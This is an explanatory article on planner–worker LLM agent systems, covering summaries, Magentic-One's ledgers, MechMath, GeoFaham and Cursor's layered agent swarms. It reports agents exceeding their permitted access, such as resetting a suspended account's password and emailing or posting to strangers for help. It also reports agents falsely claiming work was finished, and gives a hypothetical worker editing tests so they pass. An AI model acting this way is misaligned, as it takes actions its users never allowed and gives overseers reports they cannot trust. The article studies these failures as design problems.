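# Planner and Worker Architectures in LLM Agent Systems: How Plans Are Updated from Shared Summaries, and How They Fail

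## What planners, workers and shared summaries are

A large language model (LLM) takes in text, produces a text response and stops. An LLM agent is a program that lets the model act. The model requests an action, such as opening a file or running a command, and the program performs it and adds the result to the model's input. The model then chooses what to do next. Many agent systems divide the work among several agents. The planner keeps track of the overall goal, maintains the plan and assigns bounded pieces of work called subtasks. The workers each carry out one subtask at a time and report the result. Some developers call the planner an orchestrator or lead agent, and the workers executors or subagents. The planner rarely receives everything the workers saw, so it chooses the next subtask based on a summary, which is a shortened account of past work.

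### The agent loop and the context window

The word "agent" long had no agreed meaning. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison wrote on his weblog that AI engineers had perhaps agreed that an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any function that the program lets the model call, from a web search to a shell command. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, puts more weight on feedback. Unlike a fixed script, an agent revises its behaviour as observations change.

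*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's open-source coding agent. The program appends the user's message to standing instructions and a list of tools, then sends everything to the model. If the reply contains tool requests, the program runs them, appends the output and calls the model again. It stops when a reply contains no tool requests. A single user message can lead to dozens of these rounds, and each adds more text to the model's input, such as file contents, command output and error messages.

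All of that has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at one time. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Some windows can now hold a long novel. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol has room for 1.05 million tokens, and *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) puts *War and Peace* at about 753,000.

The usable part of a context window is smaller than its full size, because models recall and reason less reliably as their input grows, which engineers call context rot. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, ran four models on difficult search tasks. The models often gave up, or submitted wrong answers that they had called uncertain in their reasoning, long before they had filled their windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of hard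 web searches, one of the four (GLM-4.7) ended 58.2% of its runs that way, and prompting it to keep searching lowered the figure only to 57.8%. Summarising its history whenever it reached 32,000 tokens lowered the rate to 1.4% and raised accuracy from 33.8% to 49%, although 41.6% of runs then hit a limit without producing an answer. Longer windows also cost more to use. On three models that Belcak and colleagues measured, generating a token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000.

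The usual remedy is compaction, in which an agent replaces its long history with a summary and continues from there. Belcak and colleagues found that it does little harm to accuracy. When they made Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol compact at thresholds between 6,000 and 36,000 tokens, scores on six benchmarks of long tasks differed by −3.7 to +5.6 percentage points from those of the same models with full histories. So for frontier models on tasks of this kind, a small context window is much less of an obstacle than one might expect. But compaction does discard information, and it is easy to build a task where the loss matters. In their example, an agent tosses a coin repeatedly and must later report one particular outcome, but a summary of fixed length cannot hold every toss.

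### Why designers separate planning from execution

The split between manager and workers predates language models. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, traces it to feudal reinforcement learning, in which a manager program set sub-goals for worker programs. In LLM systems, a large part of the reason for the split is to save space in the planner's context window. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says in its guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* that a worker may use tens of thousands of tokens exploring and then return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The planner's window then fills with short reports instead of raw output.

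Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a customer-support agent that needs one fact from an order history of more than 2,000 tokens. A second agent reads the history and passes on only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. The guide gives two other reasons to split the work. Workers can run in parallel, and each can have a short list of tools, which helps because an agent with 20 or more tools often struggles to pick the right one.

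In Anthropic's tests, multi-agent systems typically used three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, and the company advises developers to begin with one agent. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes the planner as a bottleneck because it has to recognise when one worker's discovery matters to another's subtask and pass it on, and adds that details are often lost after several such handoffs. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) identifies two ways these systems can fail: an agent may stray from its plan, or it may faithfully carry out a plan that never suited the task.

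### One cycle of a plan update

The following example is invented but close to one that Anthropic uses. A company runs 12 payment services that all call an old payment library, and a planner and three workers have to move them to a new one. In the first message, the user says that no public interface may change, which means that every name and data format other programs rely on must stay the same. Nobody repeats this constraint afterwards. The planner gives each worker one service at a time. The worker edits the code, runs that service's tests and sends the planner a handoff report, the message that ends a subtask.

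Let $g$ be the goal, constraint included, and let $H_t$ be the full history after $t$ subtasks: every message, action and result of every agent. (Engineers call the log of all this a trace.) Let $p_t$ be the current plan. One cycle then runs

$$m_t = S(H_t), \qquad u_t = \pi(g, p_t, m_t), \qquad r_t = W(u_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = S(H_{t+1}).$$

The system condenses the history into a summary $m_t$. The planner $\pi$ picks the next subtask $u_t$ from the goal, the plan and the summary. A worker $W$ carries it out and returns the result $r_t$. The system adds the worker's steps and result to the history, which becomes $H_{t+1}$, and starts the next cycle with a new summary. The planner may then revise the plan, again based on the summary. With three workers, several of these cycles overlap.

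*EvoMAS* (2026), a system that builds its workflow while it runs, has a planner prompt that matches this almost line for line. The planner receives the overall task, the previous task state, the outcome of the latest step and an evaluator's feedback on it. It returns a list of subtasks with status tags, the next subtask in one sentence, and a new summary of what the system has completed. The planner therefore writes part of what it will read next time.

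The formula $r_t = W(u_t)$ assumes that the worker receives only its own subtask, which is a design choice. *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark for planner–worker systems, compares this design with three others, in which the planner and worker can both read and update a common memory, keep separate histories, or have no memory.

The formula $S(H_t)$ also implies that the whole history is reread for each summary, which most real systems do not do. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that condensing an 800,000-token session into a 100,000-token summary with Claude Fable 5 would cost about 13 dollars and take some 26 minutes of generation for a single query. Deployed agents therefore build each summary from the previous one plus whatever is new, in effect $m_{t+1} = S'(m_t, r_t)$. A detail left out of one summary is then missing from later ones too, unless an agent comes across it again.

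### The planner acts on the summary

In this scheme the planner chooses from $m_t$ and never from $H_t$. Liu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, work out the consequences for a single agent that summarises its own past, and their argument carries over to a planner. Write $s_t$ for the true state of the task, which no agent observes directly. Since the summary comes from the history and from nothing else,

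$$I(s_t; m_t) \le I(s_t; H_t),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. No summariser, however good, can add knowledge of the true state, and whatever it leaves out is beyond the planner's reach. Liu and colleagues also show what the planner's picture of the task amounts to:

$$P(s_t \mid m_t) = \sum_{h} P(s_t \mid h)\, P(h \mid m_t).$$

It is an average over all the histories $h$ that could have produced this summary, each weighted by its probability.

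Suppose a worker finishes the refunds service and reports "refunds migrated, all tests pass". It may have left the service's responses unchanged, or it may have renamed a field to suit the new library and edited the tests to match. Both histories produce the same $m_t$, so the planner assigns the next service in either case, although it should have ordered a repair in the second.

Under the inequality, a summary can still keep everything important. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to define a standard for judging summaries. A summary is sufficient if the same agent succeeds as often with it as with the full history, and it is minimal if nothing more can be removed without hurting performance. The full history is trivially sufficient but not minimal. The standard compares success rates rather than actions because most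 tasks have more than one good route.

The method searches for small programs that update such a summary after every step. On two text-based simulations, ALFWorld (household chores) and ScienceWorld (school science experiments), the programs cut the model's average input by up to 71% and 57% respectively, with no detectable systematic change in success, so much of the history is evidently unnecessary in these tasks. However, the search relied on repeated attempts at tasks from the same family, and a planner that moves 12 services once has no practice runs to learn what it will need from.

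A system can also relax the constraint by keeping the full log and giving the agent a tool to search it, which is how Belcak and colleagues answer their own coin-toss example. But the planner must still decide to search, and a summary like "All tests pass" gives it no reason to.

### Terms for progress and failure

A local check tests whether one subtask was done correctly. For the refunds service, the obvious local check is its test suite. Global progress is movement towards the user's overall goal, which here is to move 12 services to the new library while keeping every public interface intact. A worker may be unable to judge global progress. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a system in which workers never see the original task, which keeps their job simple, and a verifier receives the output of each subtask.

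A global plan update revises the whole plan rather than retrying or repairing one subtask. *Plover* (2026), a tool for steering agents that operate graphical interfaces, has three sizes of change: an edit to a single step, a patch to a short sequence, and a full replan. Only the full replan counts as a global plan update. If the first three services show that the new library cannot issue partial refunds, rerunning a worker will not help, and the planner has to reconsider the remaining services.

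Drift occurs when work gradually departs from the original goal or constraints. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found it in every agent it tested under adversarial pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), which had agents run a simulated hedge fund, found that newer models resist such pressure much better. But when these models took over a context in which a weaker agent had already drifted, they often continued the drift. A planner that relies on other agents' accounts of their work may face a similar risk, though the experiment did not test planners and workers.

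Lost context is information that was once available but is missing when an agent needs it to make a decision. Chen and colleagues describe how compaction can erase a constraint from the start of a long task, which closely fits the payment example. This can happen because the summariser keeps what seems relevant, and a rule that hasn't come up may not seem relevant until an agent breaks it.

A loop is a repetition of actions or subtasks that brings no new result. Every agent runs in a cycle by design, so something has to end it. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists the usual bounds: a maximum number of turns, a timeout, a retry limit and a budget. Without an effective bound, the same feedback that lets an agent correct itself can keep it running indefinitely. A stall is a step after which the planner judges that no progress was made. Magentic-One, a Microsoft system from 2024, counts stalls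 and replans when the count passes a threshold. A planner that judges progress from a summary can miss a stall or count one when progress was made.

### Four ways to arrange planning and memory

Designers disagree about who should plan and what the planner should read. Some use one planner that keeps a ledger, a structured record of facts, guesses, plan and progress, and rewrites it as work goes on. Magentic-One is the standard example. Others stack planners in layers above workers that report upwards, as the coding company Cursor has done with its swarms of agents. A third group has no planner in charge and lets agents coordinate through shared memory, a store that several agents rely on and that outlasts any one agent's context, following the blackboard systems of earlier AI research. A fourth group holds that one agent should do the whole job and keep the whole history, so that no information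 is lost in a handoff.

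## One planner with a written ledger

The best-known planner of this kind is in Magentic-One, which Microsoft Research released in November 2024. It directs four workers: WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer reads documents, Coder writes programs and ComputerTerminal runs them. In Microsoft's example, a user supplies a picture of a Python script that outputs the URL of a C++ program, and asks for the sum of two numbers that the C++ program produces. FileSurfer has to read the picture before Coder can work with the script, and no worker can fetch the C++ program until the script has run.

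*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal et al., 2024) gives several practical reasons for having one planner coordinate such work. The planner only has to decide which worker to call, and the worker picks from its own short list of actions. Developers can add or remove a worker without rewriting the other workers' prompts, and can run each worker on whichever model suits its job.

A single planner must keep track of the whole task, often over dozens of steps. If it relies on its conversation with the workers, context rot sets in as the conversation grows, and nothing prompts the planner to check whether the work is progressing. Magentic-One's planner therefore records what it knows and what it intends to do in a ledger, and answers a fixed set of questions before every step. The strongest argument for this design is that the ledger keeps facts separate from the plan, so the planner can still use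 them if the plan fails, and a person reading it can see why the planner chose a particular subtask.

### The task ledger and the progress ledger

Magentic-One has two ledgers. The planner writes the task ledger at the start and changes it only when it replans. Before making a plan, it sorts information about the request under four headings: facts the user gave or the planner has verified, facts to look up, facts to derive by calculation or reasoning, and educated guesses.

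The ledger has a heading for guesses because language models often recall answers from their training that may be right or wrong. When the planner lists such an answer as a guess, the workers can fall back on it if they get stuck or run out of time, without treating it as established. A false statement listed under the verified facts can do more harm, since later steps may build on it.

Once the facts are recorded, the planner reads a description of each worker and writes a plan in ordinary language that assigns every step to a worker. Neither the planner nor the workers have to follow the plan exactly. Fourney and colleagues describe it as a hint and compare it to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

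The planner writes the progress ledger afresh at every step, by answering five questions:

- Is the request fully satisfied?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which worker should act next?
- What should the planner tell or ask that worker?

The last two answers define the next subtask, which can be very small. WebSurfer turns each request into a single browser action and returns a screenshot and a description of the page. Fourney and colleagues liken this to telephone technical support, where the expert knows what to do but cannot touch the machine. WebSurfer can also answer a question about a whole document, so the planner doesn't have to request each scroll. The planner then gets the answer without seeing the document.

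To answer the five questions, the planner reads the task ledger and the current conversation. In the notation introduced earlier, where $m_t$ is what the planner reads before it picks a subtask,

$$m_t = (L_j, C_t).$$

Here $L_j$ is the task ledger after $j$ plan updates, and $C_t$ is the conversation since the latest update. Until the planner replans, it can read its workers' reports as they wrote them, not just a summary.

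### Stalls, reflection and the reset

The planner keeps a stall counter, which it raises by one each time it reports that the team is repeating itself or making no progress. While the counter is at 2 or less, the planner sends the next instruction. When the counter passes 2, the planner leaves this inner loop of single steps and returns to the outer loop, where it revises the task ledger. Fourney and colleagues describe the counter as a limited budget for recovering from small errors and getting through short periods of uncertainty.

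They specify when the counter rises, but not what happens to it after a productive step. A Microsoft guide to Agent Framework, a later library that includes the same design, describes the limit as one on consecutive stalls, which, read literally, means that a single productive step resets the count to zero. A stricter rule would subtract one instead. If a team repeatedly stalls twice and then makes a little progress, resetting to zero keeps the count from ever passing 2, so the team can go on wasting two steps out of three until it reaches some other limit. With subtraction, the count reaches 3 on the fifth step and the planner replans.

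Raising the threshold makes the planner less likely to abandon a good plan but slower to drop a bad one. Suppose the count returns to zero after any step the planner marks as productive, and its mistakes are independent of each other. If it wrongly reports a stall one time in five when the work is going well, the chance of three false alarms in a row is $0.2^3$, or 0.8%. If it recognises a real dead end seven times in ten, the chance that it does so three times in a row is $0.7^3$, or only 34%. In practice the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since the planner reads almost the same text at each step and will probably repeat the mistake of marking unproductive work as progress.

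After the third stall the planner reflects on the attempt. It identifies what may have gone wrong, what it has learned and what it might do differently. It then updates the facts and guesses and rewrites the plan. Finally, the system makes all agents clear their contexts and reset their states, and the inner loop starts again:

$$L_{j+1} = R(L_j, C_t), \qquad C_{t+1} = \varnothing.$$

$R$ is the reflection and rewriting, and the empty set means the conversation starts empty. Anything the planner does not copy into $L_{j+1}$ is lost from its own working context and its workers' contexts. Magentic-One usually loses little through summarising, but it may lose a lot at once when it updates the plan.

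The two loops continue until the planner judges the task complete or the system reaches a limit on time or attempts. The planner then reviews the full transcript and the ledger, and gives its answer or best guess.

### A plan update in the payment example

Suppose a planner of this kind runs the migration of the 12 payment services, whose public interfaces must not change. It has three coding workers, A, B and C, and sends out one instruction at a time. (Magentic-One's Coder would be unsuitable because it writes a new standalone program for every request and works poorly with existing code bases.) Two productive steps and three stalls might go as follows.

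| Step | What the planner has just learned | Loop? | Progress? | Stalls | What it does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing beyond the task ledger | No | Yes | 0 | Tells A to move the invoices service |
| 2 | A has moved invoices and all tests pass. The new library counts in cents, so A added a converter. | No | Yes | 0 | Tells B to move the refunds service |
| 3 | B cannot finish refunds, because four tests of partial refunds fail | No | No | 1 | Tells B to repair the four failures |
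| 4 | B has changed the code and the same four tests fail | Yes | No | 2 | Tells C to try another approach |
| 5 | C has found that the new library can refund only whole payments. C tried a full refund followed by a new charge, but undid it because it changed the service's public interface. | No | No | 3 | Leaves the inner loop and replans |

The planner now reflects and rewrites the task ledger.

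| Heading | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Given or verified facts | Twelve services use the old library. No public interface may change. | Twelve services used the old library, and invoices has moved. No public interface may change. The new library can refund only whole payments. |
| Facts to look up | Which functions of the old library each service uses | Which other services issue partial refunds |
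| Facts to derive | A safe order for moving the services | A safe order for the services that do not issue partial refunds |
| Educated guesses | The new library can do everything the old one did. | Few services issue partial refunds. The two libraries can run side by side. |
| Plan | Move invoices, then refunds, then the other ten services. Run all tests. | Search every service for partial refunds. Leave those that issue them on the old library and move the rest. Run all tests and tell the user which services remain. |

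The planner has replaced a false guess with a verified fact, and the new plan changes what will happen to services that no worker has opened yet. Further repair of the refunds service could not have achieved this. The planner kept the user's constraint only because it copied that sentence into the new plan.

The reset discards everything else in the conversation. The planner did not record that the new library counts in cents, so unless the worker moving the subscriptions service discovers this for itself, the service may charge customers a hundredth of what they owe. A careful worker could find the converter in the invoices service's code, but nothing in the ledger gives it a reason to look there. The ledger also omits C's failed workaround and the reason for undoing it. If the two libraries can't run side by side, another worker may again try a full refund followed by a new charge, and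 leave that workaround in place.

There are still good reasons to clear the contexts. B's context is full of attempts to make partial refunds work. The new plan has ruled those refunds out, so the old attempts take up space and can mislead B. An agent can also pick up another agent's drift from an old context, as happened in *Inherited Goal Drift*. Whether the reset helps more than it harms depends on how well the planner fills in the ledger, and Fourney and colleagues did not test the system with only the reset removed.

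### What the 2024 experiments measured

The scores that Fourney and colleagues reported are dated because they came from models that are now several generations old. The first version of the system ran on GPT-4o, and the second used OpenAI's o1-preview for Coder and for the planner's outer loop. The main benchmark was GAIA, a set of 465 questions for general assistants that require web searches, file reading and calculation. The second version answered 38% of the test questions correctly, compared with 40.5% for the best system on the public leaderboard in October 2024, 6.7% for GPT-4 alone and 92% for people. On WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on imitation websites, Magentic-One completed 32.8% of tasks, while a commercial system completed 57.1%. The comparisons between versions of Magentic-One remain more useful because they depend on the design as well as on the models of the time.

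To measure what the ledgers contributed, Fourney and colleagues replaced the planner with a simpler one from AutoGen, the Microsoft library on which they had built the system. Performance on GAIA's validation set of 165 questions fell by 31%. This is almost certainly a share of the original score rather than percentage points, because removing FileSurfer lowered performance by 39%, and the GPT-4o version scored only 32.3% on the test questions. If it scored about the same on the validation questions, a 31% fall is about ten percentage points, or some 17 questions.

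The experiment does not isolate the effect of the ledgers, because the simpler planner lacked other features too. It only chose which worker would act next, without making a plan, tracking progress, checking for loops or giving the workers explicit instructions. Because it never updated a plan, it never cleared the contexts either. The missing instructions alone could explain a large part of the drop, since each worker had to infer its subtask from the conversation.

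The ledger may help because it keeps facts available twenty steps later, or merely because answering five questions makes the planner reason longer before each decision. To separate the two, one could let the planner fill in its ledgers and send its instructions as usual, but delete what it wrote in them before the next step. If the score held up, the benefit would come from the extra reasoning rather than the record. Fourney and colleagues did not run this test, so their result supports the whole package of planning, tracking and instruction, but is little evidence for any single part.

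Removing one kind of worker lowered performance by 21% to 39%, so the entire package contributed about as much as one of the workers. But the planner probably reduced those losses by letting the agents improvise, which a system that follows a fixed sequence of steps could not have done. When Fourney and colleagues removed Coder and ComputerTerminal, the remaining agents had FileSurfer read a program and predict its output by reasoning. When they removed FileSurfer, the agents looked for an online viewer that could open a PDF.

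Fourney and colleagues also suggest that the design does better on hard tasks, because a planner adds a fixed overhead that is worthwhile over many steps but creates extra chances for error on short tasks. This is plausible, but their results are mixed. On AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming web questions, the GPT-4o version beat the best earlier system on the hardest questions (16.9 to 13.3) and lost to it on the easy ones (69.9 to 81). On GAIA the pattern was reversed, with the o1-preview version slightly ahead of the best rival on the easiest level (54.8% to 53.8%) and behind it on the two harder ones.

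They also used GPT-4o to look for the causes of failure, because the logs were too long for people to go through by hand. For each task, GPT-4o wrote a post-mortem that named a root cause, then attached short labels to it. It merged similar labels over several rounds, starting from a sample of 200 logs, and applied the final set to every log from the validation tasks. The most common label was for agents repeating unproductive actions, such as running the same failed web search again and again. The second most common was for agents marking tasks as complete without properly checking the result. GPT-4o was also the model behind most of the agents, so it may have missed the same problems in the logs that it missed during the runs, and the ranking is best read as a rough guide.

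The two most common problems occur even though Magentic-One's planner checks at every step whether the team is repeating itself and whether the request is fully satisfied. The stall counter goes up only when the planner recognises a stall, so if the planner counts a slightly reworded search as progress, the searches continue. The planner also decides whether the work is done, and nothing else checks that decision before the run ends.

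During development, a faulty configuration prevented the agents from logging in to one of the WebArena sites. They persisted until the site suspended the account, then tried to reset the account's password. In a handful of other cases, agents tried to get help from people by posting on social media or emailing textbook authors, and once by drafting a freedom of information request. These attempts failed because the agents lacked the necessary accounts or tools, or because human observers stopped them. During reflection, the planner considers what it might do differently, but none of the five questions covers whether the user would allow the new approach.

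Another limitation was that most problems took dozens of model calls, which could cost several dollars and take tens of minutes per task at the time. The system also used the same four workers for every task, and Fourney and colleagues noted that unneeded workers could distract the planner.

### Stricter ledgers in 2026

The design has outlasted the models it began with. Microsoft's source code for MagenticOneGroupChat has default limits of 20 turns in total and 3 stalls before replanning. Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announced stable versions of the same pattern for Python and .NET. A developer supplies a goal, a planner and a set of workers, and the planner checks a progress ledger after each round. The sample code allows 10 rounds, 3 stalls and 2 resets. The cap on resets stops a planner from endlessly replacing one bad plan with another, which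 the stall counter alone would allow. Developers can also have a person review the plan.

In all of these versions the ledger is text that a model writes, so it is only as accurate as the model's judgement. Newer systems restrict what can go into it. *MechMath Agent Team* (Cao, Qiu et al., 2026) describes a system for mathematical research whose ledger is closer to a database. Each entry has an identifier, a description of the subtask, the agent responsible and the current status. Only the planner may change an entry, and only when conditions that the developers set in advance are met. Ordinary software maintains the ledger and checks that every pending subtask has an owner and that the cause of every blockage is traceable. These rules are meant to prevent workers from using vague language to claim progress they have not made. In the payment example, worker B could not mark the refunds service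 as finished by writing a confident report.

MechMath's planner also keeps a graph that links each subtask to those it depends on. This lets it run independent subtasks at the same time, such as the proofs of two separate lemmas. When a subtask fails, the graph also lets the planner give it to a fresh copy of the worker, go back to an earlier planning step if the plan is at fault, or open new branches under different constraints. After a failure, Magentic-One's planner can only send another instruction, or replan and clear every agent's context. With a graph like MechMath's, the planner in the payment example could have reopened the refunds service without disturbing worker A.

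Workers in MechMath pass on their results as files, and each can write only in its own folder. A result reaches other workers once it has passed the system's validation and the planner has approved it, but the planner does not read the files. For example, when one worker has broken a theorem into lemmas, the planner wakes the worker that will verify them and passes it the file it needs. This keeps the planner's context small and leaves the full result intact for the next worker. However, the planner cannot notice when a remark in one file matters to a subtask elsewhere, and Anthropic's guide to coordination patterns treats noticing such connections as one of a planner's main duties. A planner that never opened worker A's report could not have recorded that the new library counts in cents.

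Such a system suits mathematics better than most fields because MechMath can verify a result with Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Over two months, MechMath solved 11 problems, including a question from the mathematician Nicholas Katz about generalised Airy operators. The provers, the proof checker and the mathematicians who worked with the system all contributed, so this does not show how much the stricter ledger helped.

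*GeoFaham* (Danish, Hacheme and colleagues, 2026) adapts Magentic-One's two ledgers to maps and satellite images of disasters. A typical question is which hospitals lie near the area burned in the 2023 Lahaina fire. The planner first fills in a fixed set of fields for the event, the burned area, the kind of building, the distance and the form of the answer. It then writes a plan that lists, for each step, the inputs, the expected output and the earlier steps it depends on.

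Before GeoFaham's planner sends a worker an instruction, it checks that all the steps the instruction depends on are complete and that every input exists as a saved result, not only as an expected output in the plan. It also compares details of the inputs, such as their map projections, dates and geographical limits, to see whether the operation makes sense. Without these checks, a planner using a plain-text ledger can easily carry on as though a flood map existed because the plan states that step 2 will produce one, even if step 2 failed or returned an empty file.

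After every tool call, the system saves the complete output in a shared store outside the agents' contexts and gives it an identifier, a short summary and a description of its contents. The planner and the workers exchange only the identifier, summary and description, and a worker that needs the full map has the software load it. A map that one worker has made therefore survives a change of plan even if the planner copies nothing about it into the ledger. Worker A's remark about cents would be harder to preserve this way, because it is an observation, not a tool's output.

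Danish and colleagues tested GeoFaham on 40 tasks of their own and had GPT-5.2 grade the results. It scored 0.940 out of 1 and used about 106,000 tokens per task. OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.1, the best of three general coding agents, scored 0.879 and used 795,000. GeoFaham's lead over the best rival was largest in choosing the right data (11.9 points out of 100) and in keeping to the right place and period (13.9 points). Its code was about as correct as its rivals'. This is roughly what one would expect if the checks worked, since they cover inputs and not programming. But GeoFaham also had specialised workers and prompts written for this kind of task, and no version was tested without the ledgers, so the comparison leaves the ledgers' contribution as uncertain as Magentic-One's did.

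Danish and colleagues did vary the models inside the system. With GPT-4o in every role, GeoFaham scored 0.808 on a separate scale that also graded its planning and execution. Changing only the planner to GPT-5.1 raised the score to 0.914. Errors occurred in 61.3% of runs with either planner, but the system recovered from all of them with GPT-5.1 and from 89.8% with GPT-4o. Both versions used the same ledgers and checks, so the difference in recovery came from the planner, which had to work out what had gone wrong and write a better plan.

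## Layered planners and workers that report back

One planner can read reports from four workers, but not from several hundred. If 1,000 subtasks each end in a 1,500-token report, the planner must read 1.5 million tokens, more than GPT 5.6 Sol's context window can hold. Layered systems avoid this by adding planners. A root planner divides the goal among subplanners, each of which can divide its share again, and the lowest subplanners assign subtasks to workers. With ten branches at every level, 1,000 workers report to 100 subplanners, which report to ten others, which report to the root. No planner reads more than ten reports, or about 15,000 tokens, per round of work.

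Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, gives the fullest account of such a system in three reports published in 2026. Two early ones cover an attempt to build a web browser, and one from July covers an attempt to rebuild the database SQLite. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin argues for layers by describing a large task as a tree, with the goal at the root and small pieces of work at the leaves. A single agent has to work on every leaf while keeping the branches above it and the overall goal in its context. Lin thinks this is why single agents drift on long tasks, because they either focus on the current piece and forget the goal, or remember the goal and do the piece badly. In a layered system, planners write no code, so their contexts don't fill with detail, and workers do no planning, so they can use their whole context for one piece. The tree also grows wherever the task turns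 out to be complicated, whereas Magentic-One has one planner and four workers however large the task is.

However, each layer adds a handoff, so in the example with 1,000 workers, a worker's discovery must pass through three reports to reach the root. If each report preserves a given detail 90% of the time, the detail reaches the root only 73% of the time. Layering therefore works best when most discoveries matter only within the branch where a worker makes them.

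### The designs Cursor abandoned

The browser, FastRender, began in late 2025 as Lin's side project. Lin had Claude Opus 4.5 write a plan for a browser engine and kept telling it to continue. The model wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of the work, got stuck on difficult details and often reported success when it was far from finished. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the series of multi-agent designs that followed.

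The first design had no planner. Agents with equal roles read a shared file to see what the others were doing, chose a task and updated the file. To keep two agents from claiming the same task, each agent had to lock the file before changing it, and the others waited until it released the lock. Agents held locks too long, forgot to release them or wrote to the file without one. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of one to three. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the first of the reports, gives the figure as two or three.

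Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a write only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents still avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes, because finishing the browser was no particular agent's job. (Anthropic's later swarm experiments bear on whether agents without a planner have to behave this way.)

The second design gave agents separate roles. A planner set out the whole approach, an executor was responsible for delivering it and assigned subtasks to workers, and a judge then decided whether to run another round. This solved most of the coordination problems, but each round lasted as long as its slowest worker, and agents heading in the wrong direction could not correct course until the next round.

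For the third design, Cursor merged the planner into the executor so it could revise its approach at any time without waiting for every worker. Cursor also removed the judge, since agents seemed good enough at following instructions to the end. The executor then paused at random, stopped agents that were still running, wrote code itself, handed out only a few narrow subtasks and claimed to be finished when it wasn't. Lin attributes this behavior to the executor having too many jobs, including exploring, planning, reviewing, merging and judging completion. That is plausible, but removing the judge may also have led to the false claims of completion.

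In the final design, a root planner is responsible for everything the user asked for and does no coding. When its scope is large enough to divide, it creates subplanners, each fully responsible for one part, and these can create subplanners of their own. Workers pick up subtasks, work on their own copies of the code and communicate with no one until they submit a report. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin says the project had about 2,000 agents running at once at its peak, around 300 to a machine. In one run that worked only on how the browser handles page styles, nine planners had 111 subtasks in progress and 232 finished after 46 hours.

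Lin gives no measurements that compare these designs, apart from the throughput of the twenty agents. The models also changed along the way, from Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and the January report describes a system with both subplanners and a judge, so the stages overlapped. This engineer's account is useful for its detail about failures, but it can't show how much each change helped.

### What a handoff report contains

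In Cursor's system, a worker writes one handoff report when it finishes, and the system delivers it to the planner that requested the subtask. The report covers what the worker did, any deviations from its instructions, and its concerns, findings and feedback. It arrives as a new message, which prompts the planner to act even if the planner had treated its part as finished. The planner fetches the latest code, compares the report with its plan and decides whether to create more subtasks. Any report, including a report of success, can lead to a global plan update, whereas in Magentic-One only a run of stalls does.

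In the earlier notation, planner $i$ reads

$$m^i_t = \big(\{r_j : j \in c(i)\},\; D_t\big),$$

where $c(i)$ is the set of workers and subplanners directly below it, $r_j$ is the report from each of them, and $D_t$ is whatever part of the current code it opens. The code matters because it gives the planner something to check a report against. If a worker reports "refunds migrated, all tests pass", the planner can look for a renamed field. But the more code it opens, the more its context fills with the detail that layering was supposed to keep out.

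In the payment example, suppose the root planner has given four services to each of three subplanners. The worker on the invoices service mentions in its findings that the new library counts in cents. Its subplanner can pass this on to the workers that will move its other three services, and can also report it to the root planner, which can tell the other two subplanners. The workers under those subplanners learn of the problem only after these steps, and some may have finished by then.

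When handing work down, each planner has to repeat the constraint that no public interface may change, because workers see only their subtask descriptions. If one planner omits the constraint, a worker below can rename a field and not report it, because nothing in its instructions marks the change as a deviation.

Something similar may have happened in the browser project. Cursor wanted a browser built from scratch, but agents used an existing library, Taffy, to lay out parts of the page. One agent also added QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, because it needed an engine to work with and other agents had not yet finished the browser's own. Both choices helped with a subtask but moved the project away from its goal. Lin blames the original instructions, which did not specify which components the agents had to write themselves. The instructions for a later run listed the forbidden libraries.

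### Measures against drift

Cursor introduced several measures to keep agents from drifting, starting with the continuous executor. Agents had to rewrite their scratchpad, a file of working notes, instead of just adding to it. They automatically compacted their history when they reached their context limit. In standing instructions, Cursor reminded them to reflect on their work and check that it still served the goal, and encouraged them to question assumptions and change direction.

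Rewriting a scratchpad removes outdated notes that would otherwise contradict newer ones. But each rewrite, like each round of compaction, can also drop something important.

A more drastic measure is to start again with an empty context. In the January version, the judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Lin wrote at the time that the system still needed periodic fresh starts to combat drift and tunnel vision. In the layered design, every worker starts with one subtask and no history. But the root planner may have to keep running for the whole project, which took about a week for the browser, so it still depends on summaries of its own earlier work.

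People could not correct the drift either, because they could only intervene in a run by stopping it, so the wording of the first instructions mattered a great deal. When Cursor told planners to create "many tasks", they created few, but asking for 20 to 100 made their plans much more ambitious. Prohibitions such as "no partial implementations" worked better than reminders to finish.

### Throughput before correctness

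Workers save their changes to the shared code in commits. Cursor at first required every commit to be completely correct, and work slowed badly. A single typo or changed interface could stop the whole system, because many workers left their subtasks to fix the same problem and got in each other's way. Cursor also tried an integrator, an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

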